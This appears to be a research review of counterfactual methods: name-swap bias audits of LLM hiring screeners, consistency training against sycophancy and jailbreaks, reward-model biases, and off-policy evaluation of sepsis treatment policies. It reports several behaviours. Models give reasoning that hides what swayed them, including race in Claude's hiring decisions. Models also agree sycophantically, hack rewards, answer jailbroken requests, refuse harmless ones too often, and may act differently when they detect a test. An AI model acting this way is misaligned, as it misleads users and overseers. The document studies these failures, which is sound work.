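In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent group, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because of her 20 years' experience, despite a military background and a poorly formatted résumé. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, because of the formatting and the military background. This particular reversal may be chance, but a recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

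### Editing the model's internal representation

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, its activation. Karvonen and Marks fed each open model a separate set of invented cases and compared the average activations for the two groups. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies and scaled to length 1, gives a direction u. They then changed every activation v during screening to

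v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

where v · u measures how far v extends along the direction and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If White-signalling text averages 3 along this direction and Black-signalling text averages 1, the edit sets every activation to 2. The rest of v stays as it was.

The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Encouragingly, directions taken from invented cases worked on real résumés. They also worked when Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with a line about membership in an alumni network, either from a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, that line produced average gaps of up to 7.6 points.

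However, the averages understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Mistral model favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 points under another. The largest remaining gap under any single instruction was 5.4 points, in favour of women. With about 220 pairs in each comparison, that is a net difference of only 12 decisions, so some of these gaps may be noise.

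The edit also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The share of candidates Gemma-3 12B selected for interviews also rose from 54% to 67%, above even the earlier rate for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but treating both groups equally wouldn't require a rate higher than either group had before. To make this edit, an employer would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to commercial models don't normally provide.

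### Audits from 2026

The audit by Gao and colleagues provides independent evidence on the direction of the gap. Their prompt had no instruction against bias and no description of company culture. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and none clearly favoured White ones. Most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias overcorrected, but they didn't test this, and a single older model is weak evidence for a trend.

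*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) comes closer to replicating the finding that instructions are a weak remedy, though it did not repeat the company prompts of Karvonen and Marks. In a Japanese setting, all five models rated women higher even when instructed to disregard name and gender. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

Other audits have found no effect or have cast doubt on the measurements. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a test on Indian interview transcripts in which swapping names associated with gender, caste and region made no significant difference. Some auditors make the model choose between two candidates shown side by side, which introduces errors of its own. In 41,717 such comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that one group appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of the other, and traced the difference to the order and format of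 the answers. Karvonen and Marks avoided this error by having the model judge each candidate separately, as did Gao and colleagues.

### What a name swap leaves untested

A name can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their race, because first names go in and out of fashion and parents from different classes tend to choose different ones. If a model marks down names that it associates with poverty, auditors may report the result as racial bias. They can reduce the problem by using many names, and by stating the candidate's age on both copies, as Gao and colleagues did.

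The test also misses bias based on other résumé details that correlate with group membership. A model could ignore names and still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. Both copies in a matched pair would contain the same break, so the model would pass. Removing names from résumés doesn't solve this either, as the experiment with alumni networks shows.

Kusner and colleagues set a more demanding standard, which they call counterfactual fairness. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts about a person, U the background conditions and Ŷ the model's decision. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every decision y and every alternative value a′,

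P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting the attribute to that value. The investigator computes the right-hand side with Pearl's three steps, so everything the attribute influences changes too, but a name swap leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged.

Suppose a student has a grade average of 3.2. Her group's average is 3.0 because of unequal schooling, and the other group's is 3.3. One of Kusner and colleagues' methods treats the extra 0.2 as the student's own and assumes that she would have averaged 3.5 in the other group. A fair model must then give the same answer for 3.2 in her group as for 3.5 in the other. When Kusner and colleagues used this method to predict law students' grades, the typical error was about 5% larger than for a model that used all the data, including race and sex.

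The two standards can conflict, because a screener that corrects for unequal schooling has to treat the same grade differently depending on the group, and so would fail a name-swap audit. In principle, a gap in favour of Black names could therefore bring a model closer to counterfactual fairness, but these audits don't show that the gaps are the right size to do so. Counterfactual fairness also depends on a causal model of how race affects grades and careers, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable can't fully confirm such a model.

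### Whether anyone can change race alone

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal assumption behind these tests, that an investigator can alter one variable and leave the mechanisms behind the others intact. They argue that this assumption fails for sex and race because many supposed effects of these categories are part of what it means to belong to them. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the point with a man called Jamal who attended Howard University. If we imagine him as White but keep his name and university, those details no longer carry the same social meaning, so we have changed more than his race.

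The usual reply is that an audit doesn't have to change anyone's race, only a signal of it, and measure the response. Kusner and colleagues interpret name swaps this way, as altering the perception of race. The reply works well for language models because they receive only text, so the auditor can change the name and nothing else. But such an audit can show only that a model responds to names associated with Black people, not how it treats Black applicants with their actual résumés.

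Mossé and colleagues don't think that appealing to signals answers the objection in general. They propose treating race as a summary of many lower-level facts, as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those facts, and the investigator has to say which ones and defend the choice. On this view, swapping a name and swapping a university are different tests of the same attribute, and a model may pass one and fail the other.

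### Checking every decision after deployment

An audit before deployment can miss applicants unlike those in the test. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, made an early proposal for checking each decision as the system makes it. They train a second model, G, to predict a person's group from the same features that the deployed classifier F uses. For an applicant x, they then calculate

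prediction sensitivity = |∇G(x)| · |∇F(x)|

Here ∇G(x) lists how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the predicted group, and ∇F(x) does the same for the decision. The formula multiplies the absolute values of the two figures for each feature and adds up the results. Suppose occupation has an influence of 0.6 on the predicted group and 0.5 on the decision, while education has 0.1 and 0.8. The total is 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, mostly because of occupation. If the total is far above the usual level, the system alerts a human, and it can do this without data on the applicant's actual group.

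Maughan and colleagues tried this on small neural networks that predicted incomes and reoffending. They counted a decision as suspect if the network disagreed with one retrained on data that included copies with race or sex swapped. A suspect decision had a higher sensitivity than an unsuspicious one 57% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower end of that range would be of little use to an employer. The comparison was also imperfect because the retrained network could still discriminate through features such as occupation.

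The method can raise false alarms, since a feature may be correlated with group membership without being caused by it. Because the method ignores signs, two influences that cancel each other out still add to the score. Outside auditors can't use it unless they can see inside both models, and the experiments covered tables of data, not the free text of a résumé. *Unbiasing on the Fly* (Mamman, Basri and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more direct check. The system reruns each case with the protected attributes changed and sends the case to a human reviewer if the decision changes. The paper presents this as a concept that still needs validation.

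### Retraining on swapped résumés

The simplest way to use name swaps in retraining is to add a copy of every past application with a name from the other group and the same outcome. Suppose a firm's records contain 100 people it hired, 25 of them women, and 100 it rejected, 75 of them women. A model trained on these records can learn that being a woman predicts rejection. With the copies added, women make up half of those hired and half of those rejected, so gender alone no longer predicts the outcome. Maughan and colleagues found that networks trained this way on tabular data scored much better on standard measures of equal treatment between groups.

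Adding name-swapped copies to the training data leaves other patterns in place. If the firm rejected most people who had worked part time, and most of those were women, the retrained model can still reject part-time workers. The copies also repeat old mistakes. When a manager unfairly rejected a woman, the data now also contain her résumé with a man's name and the same rejection. The model learns to treat the two applicants alike, but it may wrongly reject both.

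Retraining can also teach a language model to make equal decisions on the prompts in its training data while names still affect its decisions on other prompts. Karvonen and Marks didn't test retraining, and they think that targeted training might help. But the models they tested passed with a simple prompt and failed when a few paragraphs about the employer were added, and a retrained model could do the same. They also cite an attempt to erase race from the internals of two smaller models, which removed about half of the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. To test a retrained screener, the firm therefore needs to vary the employer, the instructions and other signals of group membership, such as universities, as well as the names.

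## Training language models on matched pairs of text

One way to make matched pairs for training a model is to copy old job applications and swap the names. Developers of language models now generate such pairs in large numbers. They train the model to respond to both versions alike when the edit shouldn't matter, and differently when it changes the right answer.

Early work used edits that change the right answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik and colleagues had people revise texts just enough to change the label. In one task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy, presumably because contradictions often contain words such as "not". People then rewrote premises so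 that the same hypothesis needed a different label and could not predict the label on its own. Retraining on the original and edited texts together lowered the hypothesis-only network's accuracy to 44%.

Training on edited examples helped mainly with edited texts. A model trained on 8,300 examples, some of them edited, got 67.1% of edited test cases right, compared with 55.4% for a model trained on 8,300 unedited ones. On ordinary test cases, the model trained on some edited examples did worse, getting 73.5% right compared with 77.8%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reported that edited examples helped models handle text from other sources no better than a similar number of unedited ones did, and could make models less robust to difficult examples.

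Joshi and He explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) that such edits can teach a model to ignore useful features that nobody edited. Suppose a film review reads "Brilliant. I've seen it three times", and the editor changes only "brilliant" to "dull". In real reviews, seeing a film three times is a good sign that the writer liked it. In the training pairs, it appears equally often under both labels, so the model learns to ignore it.

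### Consistency training

Consistency training uses edits that should not change the answer, and it needs no human labels. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the version that most later work builds on in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). Their main target was sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The method has three steps:

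1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its answer y.
2. Add a cue that shouldn't matter, such as "I think the answer is B", to make an altered prompt x′.
3. Train the model to give the answer y to the prompt x′.

The recorded answer is what the model would have said if the user had not offered an opinion. Training minimises

loss = −log p(y | x′)

If the model gives its clean answer with probability 0.2 when the hint is present, the loss is 1.61. When training has raised that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

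Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on hints of this kind, in 64 paraphrases and at various positions in the prompt. During training, the hints pointed to a random option, so some were correct. In the tests, every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model gave that answer and subtracted how often it gave it without a hint, which serves a similar purpose to subtracting a rerun baseline.

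By this measure, hints swayed the model 23% of the time before training and 3% afterwards. The researchers also tested eight influences left out of the training, such as worked examples with wrong answers. The average rate for these fell from 43% to 27%. In a control model, which had the same amount of further training on its own answers to clean prompts, the rates fell to 16% for hints and 38% for the other influences. Roughly a third of each improvement therefore came from the extra training rather than the matched pairs.

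Results for the eight other influences varied widely. The effect of wrongly labelled examples fell from 36% to 10%, but the effect of an argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67% to 59%. Swapping the order of two options had almost the same effect as before. The model also did not become more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the question. It had apparently learned to disregard certain kinds of prompting rather than to be consistent in general.

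The method also made the model less likely to defend a suggested wrong answer with a coherent argument, a problem that is hard to catch by reading the model's reasoning. On one set of exam questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did this in 27.2% of its responses before training and 15.1% after. In a manual check of 1,040 swayed answers, the written reasoning rarely mentioned the influence, much as Claude's reasons for its hiring decisions left out race.

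The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control model's fell slightly further, to 61.1%. The drop was larger, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, such as quoting a misspelt sentence exactly.

### Training on outputs and training on activations

Consistency training can also act on activations, the internal numbers that Karvonen and Marks edited in their résumé screeners. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with training on outputs. Their activation method minimises

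loss = average over l and t of ‖h_{l,t}(x′) − h⁰_{l,t}(x)‖²

where h_{l,t}(x′) is the activation at layer l and word position t for the altered prompt, and h⁰_{l,t}(x) is the original model's activation for the clean prompt. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end. When the researchers tried to match activations at every position, the training became unstable.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read prompts with hints. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

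They then trained four Gemma models and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The table gives results on MMLU, a set of exam questions the models had not trained on. Each cell shows how often the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy without a suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
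|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

On the Gemma models, both methods raised resistance by about 10 to 15 points, usually without loss of accuracy. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the methods work equally well against sycophancy, but the case for activation training on Gemini is weak. Activation training raised Gemini's resistance by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

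The methods differed much more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play, to get around a model's refusal. The clean prompt is the bare request. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model refused the bare request but answered the wrapped one, then trained it to refuse both. They also tested harmless requests that look harmful, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything.

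| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output training nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Activation training prevented fewer jailbreaks and caused fewer of these refusals. The figures for harmless requests are rough because the two sets of such requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues chose each model's settings to balance safety against helpfulness, and some settings they rejected gave milder versions of both effects. They expect that adding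 harmless requests to the training data would prevent the excess refusals, but they didn't try it.

Both methods benefit from having the model supply its own up-to-date training data. When the researchers instead used answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written years earlier to train Gemini to resist hints, Gemini's accuracy on clean questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. The benefit was less clear for jailbreaks, where the older answers came from the previous version of Gemini and sometimes worked better than fresh ones.

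### When the clean answer is wrong

The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Suppose we ask a model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and it answers 14 instead of 7. When we add "I think it's 3", it answers 3. Consistency training will teach it to give 14 both times. The flip rate for this question falls to zero, so a test that counts only flips will show an improvement even though the model's answer is still wrong.

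Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their jailbreak experiments by leaving out harmful requests that the model had answered even without a jailbreak. In their sycophancy experiments, they trained on the model's answers to all the clean questions, without filtering. Filtering would have required knowing the right answers, and part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need them.

Consistency training can also worsen a fault in the clean behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built faults into open models and applied seven kinds of consistency training, including both methods above. They made some models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to divisor problems, and the models then confirmed incorrect answers too. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs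 and usually made it worse. It more often reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for instance by writing code that passes only the known tests. The two most successful methods reduced it in 80% of runs.

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement suppresses erratic faults and reinforces stable ones. They prove that, when a method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the result depends on whether high-scoring answers are more often faulty. For example, suppose a model flatters the user half the time and flattering answers always score higher than honest ones. If the method keeps the highest-scoring of three answers, it will keep an honest one only when all three are honest, so 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the new training examples will be flattery.

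The percentages count runs and don't show how large the changes were. The models were also artificial, with faults much stronger than a developer would knowingly leave in place. But the result shows that a developer can't assume consistency training is harmless just because it only copies what the model already does.

### When the cue is relevant

Consistency training also assumes that the added text is irrelevant. Suppose the clean prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?", and the model says yes. A user then writes, "I think the answer is no, because I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. A model that has learned to discount whatever a user says before the question may still say yes.

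Even a bare hint can be worth something. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each. A user suggests B. If this user is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random, Bayes' rule gives

P(B | hint) = 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84

and the model should switch to B. If the user is guessing, and so is right 25% of the time, the probability stays at 0.3. A model that weighed hints well would respond differently to the two users.

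Consistency training doesn't appear to teach this. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two train on outputs and activations, as described above. A third matches the pattern of attention, the weights that determine which earlier words the model draws on. The fourth, rate matching, comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) and rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the hint as without it.

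Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a hint that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time, and afterwards they followed both far less. The drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by only −2 to +7 percentage points, depending on the method, so training reduced useful influence about as much as harmful influence.

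The loss function encourages this, since a model can minimise it by ignoring the hint. In addition, about 80% of the training hints were wrong. Of the 239 correct ones, 144 contradicted Gemma's clean answer, so output training taught Gemma to reject the right answer in those cases. Gupta and colleagues tried correcting the targets by keeping clean answers that were right, replacing wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropping the remaining questions. The model then followed more of the correct hints, but also more of the wrong ones.

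The effect of training also depended on the hint's position in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put all their training hints before the question. In one comparison of hints that were equally persuasive before training, activation training removed 82% of the errors Llama made because of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of those caused by hints placed after them. Output training with hints at several positions extended the effect to hints at the end of the prompt, although on Llama it halved the effect for hints at the front.

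Some of the apparent resistance came from an unrelated bias toward option D. After rate matching, Gemma chose D on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that often chooses D will seem to resist any hint that names A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this bias, the reduction for hints just after the options was only 18%.

Earlier work had found that hints affect the answer through a few attention heads, the units that move information between words. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they have without a hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the hint-induced errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training seems to have weakened this mechanism without removing it.

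These models are far smaller than current commercial ones and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Gupta and colleagues also devised the comparison of correct and wrong hints after seeing earlier results, although they had predicted in advance that correct hints would lose influence. Chua and colleagues used a larger model that reasoned before answering, and they varied the position of the hints, but they tested only wrong hints. Irpan and colleagues also tested only wrong hints. In the sycophancy data in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), every opinion also favours a wrong option, and it always comes between the question and the choices.

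Rewarding correct answers directly may be a remedy. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which hints were right half the time and the model was rewarded for answering correctly whether or not the hint was right. The model continued to perform well when the hint was right. However, developers need to know the correct answers to use this method.

### Reward models and pairs that differ in one quality

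When developers train a language model with rewards, the rewards often come from a second model. This reward model reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. If the reward model scores the two answers R₁ and R₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

σ(R₁ − R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

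A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of preference. Training minimises −log σ(R_better − R_worse).

The ranked answers usually differ in many ways. If the better ones also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. Reward models can also be sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions that they had judged correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to favouring it between 25% and 87% of the time. Editing the models' internals to remove this tendency had mixed results, and it made one model worse on these questions.

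Matched pairs can help separate the qualities of an answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome, in which a language model first lists the qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. A reward model trains on both versions, with the better one marked as preferred.

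Such edits rarely change only one thing. A clearer answer is often longer, for instance, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. Crome therefore reuses the pairs with an unrelated question. If the question is now about tax, a short and a long answer about photosynthesis are equally useless, and the training data mark them as tied. The penalty for a tie is

−½ [log σ(R₁ − R₂) + log σ(R₂ − R₁)]

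which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of 2 points raises it to 1.13. The tied pairs teach the reward model that length alone earns nothing, at least when neither answer is relevant. It could in principle still favour length among relevant answers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. With Gemma-2-9B as the base and one standard type of reward model, Crome scored 87.8%. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. Crome's largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, where it scored 87.1% and RRM scored 74.7%. Results on difficult chat questions were less consistent, and with Qwen2.5-7B as the base, Crome did worse on them than RRM.

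They also tested the reward models on text with paraphrases, irrelevant insertions and other changes that shouldn't affect the ranking. Crome beat the alternatives on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Because these drops are similar, Crome's lead on altered text seems to come mostly from ranking answers better even without the changes, and less from being robust to them.

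Paraphrasing seems an easier way to make tied pairs, since two wordings of one answer should get the same score. Srivastava and colleagues found that it helped, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

### Traces left by rewriting

The model that rewrites the text can also make changes it was not asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when told to change something else. They demonstrated the problem by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, a feature that should not affect a reward model's score.

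One review began with "It" and contained many typos, and the reward model gave it a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with "It" again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither contains typos.

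In general, let y be an answer that has the attribute, y′ a rewrite without it, and y″ a rewrite of y′ that restores it. RATE estimates the effect of the attribute as the average of

R(y″) − R(y′)

over many answers. For answers that start without the attribute, the subtraction runs the other way. In the typo experiment, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from the truth.

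The accidental changes cancel, assuming that they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. If GPT-4o adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, RATE will count the effect of bullet points as an effect of length.

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than it appeared to have in a plain comparison of long and short answers. They conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models they tested was designed to correct several biases of another, including its bias towards length. They estimated that it had improved less than it seemed to, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

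The same traces can spoil training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 correct answers written by people, all with a few typos. She asks a language model to insert a factual error into each one, and it also fixes the typos. The reward model can then rank all 1,000 pairs correctly by scoring the answer with typos higher. By that rule, it will score a wrong answer with typos above a correct one without them, and a language model trained on its scores may learn to make typos.

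She could borrow RATE's idea of rewriting twice. The same model would restore the correct fact in each altered answer, and she would train on the two rewrites, both free of typos. Reber and colleagues used double rewriting only for measurement, where it is enough for the traces of rewriting to cancel on average. In training, the reward model learns from individual pairs and can still exploit any trace that is more common on one side. The developer would also have to check that the second rewrite really restored the fact.

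### What a held-out test has to vary

A test for these failures needs questions with known answers, and it has to vary both whether the model answers correctly without the hint and whether the hint is correct. New questions with the same kind of hint won't reveal the failures.

| Answer without the hint | Hint | What the model should do | What consistency training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keep its answer | Keep its answer |
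| Right | Right | Keep its answer | Keep its answer |
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the suggested answer | Keep its wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Find the right answer | Keep its wrong answer |

Results for each row should be reported separately, because a gain in the first row can offset a loss in the third when they are averaged. Some of the added text should contain a fact that changes the answer, like the warfarin in the example above, and some should contain one that doesn't. Jailbreak training should likewise include harmless requests in the same kind of wrapping as the harmful ones.

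The test also has to put the hint in positions that didn't appear in training and include other kinds of influence, such as an argument or a wrongly labelled example. Shuffling the answer options exposes a model that has only learned to prefer one letter.

To detect traces left by a rewriting model, the tester needs pairs from a different rewriting model or from people. The tester can also add the suspected trace to the better answer in half the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half. If a reward model ranks 95% of the first half correctly but only 55% of the second, it is relying on the trace.

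Finally, the comparison should include a model that had the same further training without altered prompts. Gupta and colleagues tested such a control on Gemma and found that it achieved two thirds of output training's reduction on the trained hint. Some test prompts should resemble ordinary conversations, since a model may behave differently with real users if it detects that it is being tested.

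## Estimating the effect of sepsis treatments that were not given

A doctor can't rerun a patient's case to see whether the patient would have lived on another drug, the way an auditor can rerun a model with an edited résumé or prompt. The doctor has to estimate the answer from the records of other patients who got that drug, and their doctors usually had a reason for choosing it.

Researchers often study this problem using sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Intensive care units keep detailed records of sepsis patients, and doctors disagree about how to treat them. Two of the main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Too much fluid can damage organs, and nobody knows the best doses for a given patient.

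### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They trained this research policy, the AI Clinician, on records of what human clinicians had done and evaluated it on more such records, without using it to treat patients.

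The training data came from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, of which the researchers used 80% for learning. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described it as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It has four parts:

- States: an algorithm sorted patients' readings on 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, into 750 groups of similar readings. Death and discharge are two further states.
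- Actions: five dose levels of fluid, including none, combined with five of vasopressor, which makes 25 treatments.
- Transitions: the researchers counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
- Reward: 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99.

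The value of giving treatment a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + 0.99 V(s′)]

where T is the probability of moving to state s′, R the reward on arriving there, and V the reward to expect afterwards. The computer starts with a random policy, works out these values, switches to the best treatment in every state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome. They estimated a value of 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Without discounting, a value v corresponds to a death rate of (100 − v)/200, so 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die, and discounting makes the implied rate lower still. Under the doctors' treatment, 16.4% died. A policy that at least halved deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary,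 given that, as Komorowski and colleagues note, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce these deaths with new treatments had all failed.

The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under the policy, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

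### Weighting the patients who match

The value of 84.5 estimates how the new policy would have done with patients whom somebody else treated. Komorowski and colleagues calculated it with a form of importance weighting, which is easiest to understand for a single decision. Let π₀ be the doctors' policy, π₁ the new one, and Y an outcome that is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. The survival rate under the new policy is

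V(π₁) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π₁(a | x) E[Y | x, a]

Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) gives

V(π₁) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π₀(a | x) × [π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[Y | x, a]

Apart from the ratio in square brackets, this is an ordinary average over the logged data, in which the doctors chose treatments according to π₀. We can therefore estimate the new policy's survival rate by giving each recorded patient the weight w = π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x) and averaging w × Y. The doctors must sometimes have given every treatment the new policy would choose, or the formula divides by zero.

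Suppose a hospital has these records for a drug:

| Condition | Treatment | Patients | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Drug | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Mild | No drug | 80 | 68 (85%) |
| Severe | Drug | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Severe | No drug | 20 | 10 (50%) |

Of the 100 patients who got the drug, 66 survived, compared with 78 of the 100 who didn't. Treated patients did worse only because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases. To evaluate a policy of giving it to everyone, we weight the treated mild patients by 1/0.2 = 5, the treated severe patients by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and untreated patients by 0. The estimated survival rate is (18 × 5 + 48 × 1.25) / 200 = 75%. The same calculation for a policy of never giving the drug gives 67.5%, so the drug saves an estimated 7.5 patients in 100.

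With several decisions in a row, the probability of a patient's whole history under a policy π is

P(s₀) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t) × T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

When we divide this probability under π₁ by the same probability under π₀, the terms for the patient's starting state and physiology cancel out and leave

w = Π_t π₁(a_t | s_t) / π₀(a_t | s_t)

The method's great advantage is that it doesn't require a model of how the body responds. Its drawback is that the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and the doctors chose that dose with probability 0.2 at each of five steps. A patient who received all five recommended doses gets a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125, but only about 3 patients in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032) would receive all five.

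If three patients in 10,000 match and two of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 3,125 / 10,000 = 62.5%. If four match and all survive, the estimate is 125%, which is impossible. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This gives estimates of 67% and 100%, but they still depend on only three or four patients.

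The effective sample size expresses this as a number of patients:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If only three patients match and they have equal weights, the effective sample size is 3, even if the hospital holds thousands of records. In the table above, the 100 treated patients have unequal weights, so their effective sample size is 200² / 625 = 64.

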